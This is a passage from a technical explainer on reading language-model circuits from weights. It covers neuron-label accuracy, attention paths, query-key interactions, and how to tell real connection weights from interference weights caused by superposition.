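The lower purity means that many features also activate on texts that their WeightLens description doesn't cover. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as a sign that many features also depend on context. They attribute the low faithfulness partly to redundancy in the model, since changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect. Having GPT-4o mini rewrite the descriptions made little difference.

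These results apply only to features that WeightLens can describe. A feature gets a description only if at least one candidate token activates it, which happened for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. Features that failed this test also got poor descriptions when researchers described them from texts that activate them, so they seem to be harder to describe by any method.

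WeightLens has this restriction because it describes a feature by listing tokens that each activate it alone, and so treats the upstream features as alternatives. It could describe our "court" neuron if the bias were −0.5, because "court" alone would activate it. With a bias of −1.5, neither "court" nor "plaintiff" would activate the neuron alone, so WeightLens would discard both. WeightLens can still handle two inputs that must occur together if the same token supplies both, as when a feature needs a word that is both capitalised and the name of a river.

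For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method, CircuitLens, which does need texts and a language model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses the weights of GPT-2 small and only one calibration text to find first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding passage.

WeightLens shows that a description can pass from feature to feature along virtual weights and stay accurate if someone checks it at each layer. Ordinary neurons would probably be harder to describe this way, because more of them respond to several unrelated things.

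### Errors in the upstream labels

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides reverse engineering a network into understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. He adds that we can understand the weights only if we understand the neurons. If the labels of the upstream neurons are wrong, an explanation built from them will be wrong even if every connection weight is exact.

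*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured how often GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons are wrong. The researchers randomly sampled 300 of the neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, about 1,700 by their count. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. A manual check found that more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

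On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated the neuron (the precision), and the label covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron (the recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday. The sampled labels were some of the best in the collection, and within the sample, labels with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

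Huang and colleagues explain why a bad label can get a high score. OpenAI scored each neuron's label on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong half the time, but this affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts, which is unlikely. A test therefore has to include phrases that fit the label but might not activate the neuron.

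The effect of label errors depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose every upstream label has a precision of 0.64 and the errors are independent. If the downstream neuron requires two upstream neurons to be active at once, a text that fits both labels will activate both only 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time. If it requires three, the figure is 26%. If either of two is enough, at least one will be active 87% of the time, so an explanation with alternatives is much less affected by label errors. An explanation that relies on inhibition is also unreliable, because the inhibiting neuron will be inactive on 36% of the texts that fit its label.

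Low recall has a similar effect. If a downstream neuron needs two upstream neurons to be active and each label covers half of what activates its neuron, only a quarter of the downstream neuron's activations will occur on texts that fit both labels, and the composed explanation would miss the rest.

These calculations may be too pessimistic because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A neuron with a high threshold depends on strong upstream activations, which GPT-4's labels describe best. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's effect on the model's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs, so weak activations matter too.

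Grouping upstream neurons with the same label could reduce the errors, since the neurons could offset each other's mistakes, but the available evidence suggests that the shared label adds little. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by training a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations of several neurons with similar labels. Using 16 neurons instead of one raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.60 to 0.73. But 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from training a classifier on many neurons.

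They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's behaviour. In one task, they gave the model a sentence like "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of neurons labelled as responding to locations with those from the same sentence about another country. They then checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect. This result weakens composed explanations less than the low precision and recall do, because the label of an upstream neuron only has to describe what activates it. The connection weight already gives its direct effect on the downstream neuron.

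Vague labels also make hypotheses hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. A hypothesis built from several such labels can fit almost any result. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations may be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language.

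Some of this has improved. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of neurons and learned features, uses a modified version of OpenAI's method. According to its *np_token-act-pair-logits* page, its developers began showing the explaining model the tokens that a neuron promotes in May 2025, and told it to be concise and leave out wording like "phrases related to". This makes the labels easier to test, though a shorter label isn't necessarily more accurate.

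EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that explaining 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It reports that the explanations are similar to human ones. This is encouraging because OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. But people also make mistakes when they label a neuron from the texts that activate it.

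An investigator who wants to explain a single neuron doesn't need labels for the whole model. Testing the labels of 20 upstream neurons on 20 sentences each takes 400 sentences, which a small model can process in seconds. The investigator can then use the counterexamples to revise labels that fail, which OpenAI found to improve scores, before combining the labels into a hypothesis about the downstream neuron.

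## Paths through attention and intermediate layers

In the "court" example, the later neuron got its information about legal text from neurons at the same token. But the word "court" alone doesn't show that a text is about law, so an attention head must have copied that information from other words. The head might also pass it directly to the later neuron, bypassing the earlier neurons at that token. A connection weight between two neurons doesn't account for this route or for any route through a third neuron.

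### The weight through one head

Take an upstream neuron that is active at an earlier token (the source) and a downstream neuron at the current token. A head in a layer between them multiplies the source's stream by its value matrix, which compresses it to a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2). It then multiplies the result by its output matrix, which expands it back to the length of the stream. We can combine the two into a single matrix *M*, usually called the OV matrix, and fold in the gain of the head's normalisation step. If *ũ* is the upstream neuron's centred output vector and *v* holds the downstream neuron's effective input weights, then

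weight through the head = *v* · (*Mũ*)

Like a connection weight, this number is fixed once training ends. The upstream neuron's actual contribution is

*A* × *c* × [*v* · (*Mũ*)] / (*Z*ₛ × *Z*ₜ)

where *c* is its activation at the source, and *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ are the normalisation denominators at the source and the current token. *A* is the attention weight that the head gives to the source, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the text. If the weight through the head is 0.5 and the upstream activation is 4, the contribution (ignoring normalisation) is 1.8 when *A* is 0.9 but only 0.1 when *A* is 0.05.

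The head can also attend to the current token, so even for two neurons at the same position, the direct weight may give only part of one neuron's effect on the other.

Elhage and colleagues compare these weights to the grid of weights between two neurons in an image model, with attention heads taking the place of positions in the grid. A head that always attends to the previous token acts like the cell one step to the left. Other heads attend to tokens based on their content, so a "position" might be the most recent verb.

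GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads in each layer. A neuron in its first layer has one direct weight to a neuron in its last layer, and 1,175 weights that each pass through a single head.

### Heads that activate particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for attention heads that drive individual neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia. They studied next-token neurons, whose output vectors strongly promote one particular token. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 strongest from each of the last five layers and found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated each neuron most. For each prompt, they scored every earlier head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights. This score includes the effect of the attention weights because it uses the head's output on that prompt. They counted a head as active if its score was more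 than two standard deviations above the mean.

Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's prompts. One head helped activate the "as"-predicting neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in rankings ("debuted at number one") and from another in identification numbers ("passport number"). The neuron's output vector is the same in both cases, so its token list can't show that the two heads detect different uses of the word.

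Neo and colleagues then had GPT-4 explain when each head was active and use the explanation to classify ten new prompts. They scored each explanation by averaging the accuracy of its "active" and "inactive" predictions. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly better than the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing. They report that the mean beat a random baseline in every model they tested. The "as" and "number" heads are good evidence that heads can supply context directly to a neuron, but they don't show that most heads do so in a way we can describe. The method also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

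### What determines the attention weight

Suppose the matrices *Q* and *K* produce a head's query and key vectors, each with *d* entries, from the streams *x*ₜ at the current token and *x*ₛ at the source. The attention score is then

score = (*Qx*ₜ) · (*Kx*ₛ) / √*d*

Both streams are sums, so the score splits into one term for each pair of a unit at the current token and a unit at the source. Leaving out normalisation and the division by √*d*, the term for a pair with activations *c*₁ and *c*₂ and output vectors *u*₁ and *u*₂ is

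*c*₁ × *c*₂ × [(*Qu*₁) · (*Ku*₂)]

The part in square brackets is the query-key weight. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each stream when the other is fixed. If either activation is zero, the term is zero, so we can't say how a neuron affects a head's attention without knowing what is active at the other token. The earlier calculation for neurons that switch heads off avoided this problem because the first token's key is the same on every text.

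The number of neuron pairs is a serious obstacle. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 upstream neurons on each of the query and key sides, which gives about 90 billion query-key weights. Far fewer pairs matter at once with learned features, because only a few features are active on any token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows that one can compute the weight for every pair of features in advance and then reconstruct a head's attention efficiently. On one example text, one active pair had a much larger weight than any other. The paper also separates the average part of each query and key from the token-specific part. Some attention comes from keys that attract the average query, and some only from a particular combination of query and key.

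Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. In these models, the query-key weight between two neurons varies with the distance between the two tokens, so a single number per pair of neurons isn't enough.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that make a head attend to a token may differ from the ones it copies. A head might attend to a token because it is a name, but copy information about which name it is. The weight through the head would then show that the specific name affects a downstream neuron, but not what made the head attend to the token.

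### Tokens compete for attention

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token that scores 4 reduces the first token's share to 12%, although the first token's score and its weight through the head haven't changed.

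Researchers have disputed how much anyone can read from a transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a one-layer transformer without MLPs is a combination of a table of token pairs and several tables of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram links an earlier token and the current token to a likely next one. For example, "keep" followed later by "in" makes "mind" more likely. They said one could read these tables from the weights without running the model.

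This is false if it means that the model and the tables are mathematically equivalent. Suppose there are only four texts: "A C ? T", "A D ? F", "B C ? F" and "B D ? T". The model has to predict the letter after the question mark. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the advantage of T over F. The amounts for A and C must add up to more than zero, and so must those for B and D, so the total of all four is positive. But the amounts for A and D must add up to less than zero, and so must those for B and C, so the same total is negative. (A constant contribution from the question mark doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both totals.) Therefore, no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

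A one-layer transformer can solve it with two heads:

| Earlier letters | First head attends to | First head promotes | Second head attends to | Second head promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | C | T | A | Nothing |
| A and D | D | F | A | Nothing |
| B and C | B | Nothing | C | F |
| B and D | B | Nothing | D | T |

The first head scores B so highly that B, when present, takes nearly all the attention, and the head copies nothing useful from it. The head's weights contain the rule that C followed by a question mark predicts T, but this rule works only when B is absent. Similarly, a head in a real model might suggest related nouns in news articles but not in computer code, where it attends to programming keywords instead.

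One of the authors accepted the example, described it as competition between skip-trigrams, and said the team hadn't meant to claim that skip-trigrams act independently. The author compared the tables to a list of how strongly proteins bind to a target, which is correct even though a protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one. Elhage and colleagues had also mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens.

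The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether someone who knows the tables understands the model. The objection is that an entry can't be understood without the other entries and the texts the model usually sees. The author replied that an account of typical texts alone could fail on unusual ones, whereas the full list of scores still applies to them. This is a good reason to calculate the weights, but to explain a neuron's behaviour we also need to know which tokens tend to occur together.

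### The "Aunt Sally" example

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced this prediction through learned features while keeping every attention weight fixed at its value for the text. They found strong connections from features for "Sally" at the earlier token to features that make the model output "Sally". This correctly identifies the earlier "Sally" as the source of the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

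Elhage and colleagues had already found a mechanism for such repetitions in two-layer models and called it induction. One head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to the position with this record and copies "Sally" from it. The record about "Aunt" affects only the later head's key. It may have no weight through that head's OV matrix, and would then be missing even from a complete list of the units that feed the prediction.

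Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, reanalyzed the example using query-key terms for pairs of features. They found that heads copied "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, as expected. The heads that later attended to "Sally" searched both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where selected heads, between 3% and 10% of the model's total, computed their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because others compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

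A second example shows that nearly the same sources can lead to opposite answers. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that mark the statement as true or false receive strong input from features at the word "banana". Small differences in these inputs don't explain the different answers, but Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carry them. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of one set of heads and lowers those of another, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

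This method explains a token's score but not its share of the attention, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to find which features kept a head from attending to the other tokens.

### Paths multiply with depth

A path can also run through several heads in different layers. Its weight is the dot product of *v* with the upstream output vector after each head's OV matrix has been applied in turn, and its effect is multiplied by each head's attention weight. The table counts the paths from a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 XL to one in the last, excluding those through other neurons.

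| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 1,175 |
| Two | 675,625 |
| Three | About 253 million |

There are about 10⁶⁶ paths, counting those of every length. Most of them presumably have very little effect. Elhage and colleagues removed the paths that run through two attention heads in sequence from a two-layer model, keeping its attention weights fixed, and its predictions got only slightly worse. But they thought such paths could matter much more in larger models.

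Paths through intermediate neurons have no fixed weight, because the nonlinearity comes in between. If a middle neuron has connection weights *k*₁ from the upstream neuron and *k*₂ to the downstream one, a small change in the upstream activation has an effect of about

*k*₁ × *g*′ × *k*₂

per unit, leaving out normalisation. Here *g*′ is the slope of the nonlinearity at the middle neuron's current pre-activation. With a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so the text decides whether the path is open. Our two neurons in GPT-2 XL have 294,400 possible middle neurons between them. A near-zero connection weight is therefore weak evidence that one neuron doesn't affect another.

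Kamath and colleagues avoid long paths by describing the residual stream in terms of learned features at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers, so no connection passes through more than one attention head in sequence. But they have to approximate each MLP layer by its response to small changes on the text being studied, so their findings may not apply to other texts.

### Channels between heads

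Another way to reduce the number of paths is to find out which heads communicate. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this. If *W*₁ is the OV matrix of an earlier head and *W*₂ is the matrix with which a later head reads the stream, then

composition score = ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖ / (‖*W*₂‖ × ‖*W*₁‖)

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *W*₂ can be the later head's OV matrix, if we want to know what the head copies, or the product of its query and key matrices, if we want to know where it attends. In a two-layer model, the score identified the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads. The team later found a bug in their calculation, and the corrected scores still showed this link but also showed that two induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

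The score worked poorly in a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried it on heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to interact. These heads help complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". "Inhibition heads" reduce how much a "mover head" attends to the repeated name, so that the mover head copies "Mary". These known pairs did not score reliably higher than random heads.

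Merullo and colleagues then use singular value decomposition to split each head matrix into a sum of 64 components. Each component reads from one direction and writes to one direction, like a neuron without a nonlinearity.

A calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong components that point in random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The heads' composition score would be about 0.036. If one component of the earlier head writes exactly into the space that the later head reads, the score for the whole matrices rises only to about 0.039, but the score for that component alone rises from about 0.036 to 0.125.

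The real heads behaved much like this. In one inhibition head, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although in one of the four heads the deletion had little effect on its own.

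The method also recovered nearly all of the known circuit for this task from weights alone, but the researchers started from interactions they already knew about. It did not recover the channel from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys. The "Aunt Sally" example depends on this kind of connection.

### Explaining attention from weights

Singular value decomposition always produces components at right angles to one another, but the channels a model uses don't have to be. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a decomposition of the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each matrix into pieces that also read and write one direction each, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given token. For each head and each distance between tokens, a query piece and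 a key piece have a fixed interaction strength.

In the second of the four layers, one query-key pair had a strong positive interaction at short distances in several heads. Deleting its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads, while deleting any other query piece made no visible difference. The layer spread what looks like the behavior of a single "previous-token head" across several heads. Ranking paths head by head could underestimate such a mechanism, because each head carries only part of it. Bushnaq and colleagues also needed some data for their fixed measure, because a piece's typical sign on real text determines whether an interaction raises or lowers attention.

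In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) combine the weights with a single run of the model. They split the product of a head's query and key matrices into singular directions and measure what each earlier component wrote along them. They then remove these signals one at a time, most important first, until the head's attention to a chosen token falls below a threshold. After each removal, they recalculate the softmax over all the tokens, so the result accounts for competition between tokens for attention.

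An earlier version of the method, which Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used a linear approximation of attention. On the task with two names, it found an average of 7,086 connections per prompt in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 215 for the new version. The new version also defines its signals more narrowly, so competition accounts for only part of the reduction.

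A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and each description was then tested on whether it fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a fairly weak test, and all the signals came from 100 prompts for one task. Franco and colleagues also treat each MLP layer as a single component. Explaining a head's attention in terms of neurons would still require dividing the layer's signal among them, using each neuron's activation and the dot product of its output vector with the singular direction.

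## Large weights that do no useful work

Even when one neuron affects another only through the direct path, a large connection weight between them may be an interference weight. If it is, an explanation that relies on that weight describes a relationship that either doesn't help the model or makes it worse.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a stream with only two dimensions has to carry three unrelated features. Their directions overlap least if they are 120 degrees apart:

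feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a model represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and three later neurons each copy one feature by using its vector as their input weights. Researchers call this an identity circuit because its output should equal its input. The weight from a feature to its own copy is 1, and the weight to each of the other two copies is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. These negative weights exist only because a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular directions. The task involves no inhibition, but someone who read the weights would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

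The table gives the neurons' outputs for several inputs, with no bias.

| Values of the three features | Pre-activations | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros and the copy is perfect. When two features are equally active, each copy loses half its value. If one is much weaker than the other, its copy is zero. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, so all three copies are zero.

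These errors are small on average if the features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others and always with a value of 1, then two or more are active on about 0.1% of inputs, and the squared error, summed over the three copies, averages 0.0006. A model that kept two features at right angles and dropped the third would have an average error of about 0.02, over 30 times as much. Training therefore favours the overlapping arrangement, including its weights of −0.5.

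The ReLU can remove the interference in this example because the interference is negative. If two features were 60 degrees apart, the weight between them would be +0.5, and either feature would partly activate the other's copy. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) classes such positive overlaps as the harmful kind. A bias of −0.5 would remove this interference, but it would also subtract 0.5 from every correct output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same compromise in trained toy models, which suppress small interference but also shrink the real values.

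Positive overlaps are unavoidable in large models. In a space with *d* dimensions, at most 2*d* directions can all have overlaps of zero or less with one another. The limit is 3,200 for GPT-2 XL's residual stream, but a single layer has 6,400 neurons.

### What counts as interference

Olah, Turner and Conerly studied this effect in small networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (July 2025). They call the general problem weight superposition, where overlap among the features at both ends of a set of connections forces the weights between them to overlap too. The paper is an informal note, and they asked readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

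The first network compressed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then recovered them. It was trained twice from different random starting points. The useful weights, which connect each feature to its own recovered copy, were clearly positive in both runs. The rest, called interference weights, were unrelated between runs. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between runs, but the interference weights still didn't.

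In this network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. Removing it is harder in real models. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose useful weights and apparent interference weights overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate a more complicated circuit:

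*y* = ReLU(*Ax* − 0.1)

The network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. The matrix *A* divides the features into eight groups of 16 and contains about a tenth of the possible connections within each group, or roughly 205 real connections. But the trained network has 16,384 virtual weights, one for every input-output pair. Real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

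Olah and colleagues offer two ways to distinguish real weights from interference. The first defines interference as any difference between a weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the model didn't need to compress its features. The second counts a weight as real if removing it on its own raises the loss, and as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

Both definitions class the −0.5 weights in our example as interference. They differ on a weight that should be 1.0 but that compression has reduced to 0.7. Under the first definition, this weight contains −0.3 of interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because removing it would make the model worse.

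The second definition is easier to apply but involves testing weights one at a time. Suppose two upstream features always occur together and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 to an unrelated neuron, so that their contributions cancel. Removing only one weight would leave the other's contribution uncancelled and could raise the loss, so both would count as real, even though removing both together would change nothing. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, raise the general objection that testing single weights misses how they interact.

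Both definitions also take a great deal of computation to apply. A set of ten million learned features has 100 trillion pairs, and even GPT-2 XL's neurons would need 46 billion separate removals, each tested on a large amount of text.

### Filtering by co-activation

Checking whether two units are ever active together takes much less compute. If a neuron for knitting is active only when a later neuron is inactive, a positive weight between them raises the later neuron's pre-activation but never enough to activate it, so the weight has no effect on that neuron's output.

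Ameisen and colleagues applied this idea to learned features by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation. If *V* is the virtual weight and *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the source (the upstream feature) and the target (the downstream one), the two versions are

expected residual attribution = *V* × average of (*a*ₛ if the target is active, otherwise 0)

target-weighted version = *V* × average of (*a*ₛ × *a*ₜ) / average of *a*ₜ

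Both measures are averages over all tokens in a sample of text. The first averages the source's direct contribution to the target, counting it as zero where the target is inactive. The second gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

In an invented example with 1,000 tokens, the target neuron responds to courts of law. Its activation is 2 on five tokens, 0.5 on another five, and 0 on the rest. Each source neuron has an activation of 1 when it responds, except the last, which has an activation of 20 on every token.

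| Source | Virtual weight | Active together with the target | Expected attribution | Target-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.8 | On the five strong tokens | 0.004 | 0.64 |
| Palaces | 0.8 | On the five weak tokens | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Knitting | 1.2 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis | −1.0 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Any text | 0.05 | On all ten | 0.010 | 1.00 |

Both measures remove knitting, which has the largest weight, and the target-weighted measure also puts legal text well above palaces. But both rank the source that responds to any text first, although its weight is tiny and its constant contribution can't explain when the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had high target-weighted scores. Ranking by variance, as Knittel and Pfister do, would give this source a score of zero.

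The measures also treat tennis the same way as knitting, but tennis may never occur with the target because it prevents the target from activating, and an explanation should mention that. The more effective the inhibition is, the more reliably a co-activation filter deletes the connection. This would matter in a real case described by Ameisen and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer a question, and features for familiar people and places suppress them. When the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive.

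The filter helped on real features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes an 18-layer research model name a game. Many of the features with the largest weights to or from it had no clear relation to games. Ranking by the target-weighted measure removed many of these and kept sensible connections, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

Ameisen and colleagues then took 1,000 features and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Many connected pairs were never active together, including a significant share of those with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Pairs with strong negative weights were often never active together either, but successful inhibition would produce the same pattern. They call the result suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare texts where a connection matters. Turner, Wu and Batson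 (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe it as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the conclusion in the original appendix is about the 18-layer model.

Another way to avoid interference is to study only the features that are active on a narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without correction. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5. However, the resulting account covers only the chosen task.

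### The cheap measures compared

On their second toy network, Olah and colleagues tested four measures that need little compute: the raw weight, the two attribution measures and how often two units are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They argue that the number of real weights a measure finds matters less than how much those weights contribute to the model's performance, since missing an important weight is much worse than missing a marginal one. The measures looked much more promising when judged by contribution.

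Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with one change, keeping the matrix that compresses the features fixed during training. They compared the same four measures with two methods that use the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. The first, expected gradients, averages the gradient at random points between removing a weight and keeping it. The second, their own method, learns a score for every weight. It repeatedly keeps only the highest-scoring weights, varying how many it keeps, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

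Both methods far outperformed the four measures that need little compute. They identified the weights with the largest individual effects on the loss almost as well as measuring every effect directly. One version of the learned scores selected a subset of weights that had a lower loss than the full trained network, because leaving out the other weights removed harmful interference. This suggests that investigators should use gradients when they have enough compute. However, the test involved only 16,384 weights, and its results may not hold for the billions of weights in a language model.

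### A transformer small enough to measure

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real transformer small enough for compute-intensive tests. It has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on English text and computer code. It has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is an exact product of the model's matrices.

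They replaced the MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept its reconstruction error as a separate correction, and wrote out the virtual weights in six families. "Tokens" here includes both the model's vocabulary and its 1,024 position vectors. The counts are calculated from the sizes of the parts.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Logits | Direct | 21 million |
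| Tokens | Features | Direct | 21 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 17 million |
| Tokens | Logits | Through an attention head | 84 million |
| Tokens | Features | Through an attention head | 84 million |
| Tokens | Tokens | Attention scores | 105 million |

The total is 331 million virtual weights, from a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's predictions change without it, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, measured in nats.

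For a weight *w* to the logit of some token, they estimate effectiveness as

½ × *w*² × average of [*s*² × *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability of the token. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a source that is active, with *s* = 1, on one token in 1,000. If the target token then has a probability of 0.3, the effectiveness is 0.00042. If its probability is 0.00001, the effectiveness is 0.00000002, about 21,000 times lower. The weight changes the logit equally in both cases, but a token that is so unlikely stays unlikely.

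One way to test a weight into a feature is to recalculate the feature's activation without the weight and estimate how the change affects the model's predictions. This also detects negative weights that keep the feature inactive, which co-activation filters miss as their main weakness.

Removing a weight to a logit changes the loss at one token by

log[1 − *p*(1 − *e*^(−*sw*))] + *sw* if the target token comes next

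and by the logarithm alone if it doesn't. With *w* = 2, *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.3 when some other token comes next and raises it by 1.7 when the target does. The weight is therefore helpful if the target comes next more than about 15% of the time. If the target never comes next, any positive weight to it is harmful.

Helpfulness takes a lot of data to estimate, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight, using about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

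### Large weights, good and bad

In one text, the model correctly predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". By the formula above, this weight can only do harm, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" does very little harm, because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues re-ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals. They believe the "utions" weight is the first interference weight that anyone has demonstrated inside a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so errors in the transcoder can't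 explain it.

Some large weights are useful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights to tokens such as "European". The largest of these weights are very helpful, and ranking by effectiveness barely changes the list. The results are less clear for a feature for the ends of French and other European words. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

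One example is a feature that activates on line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from position vectors, which would suggest that it depends on where a token is in the text. But position also affects the feature through attention, and this second input nearly cancels the first. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate.

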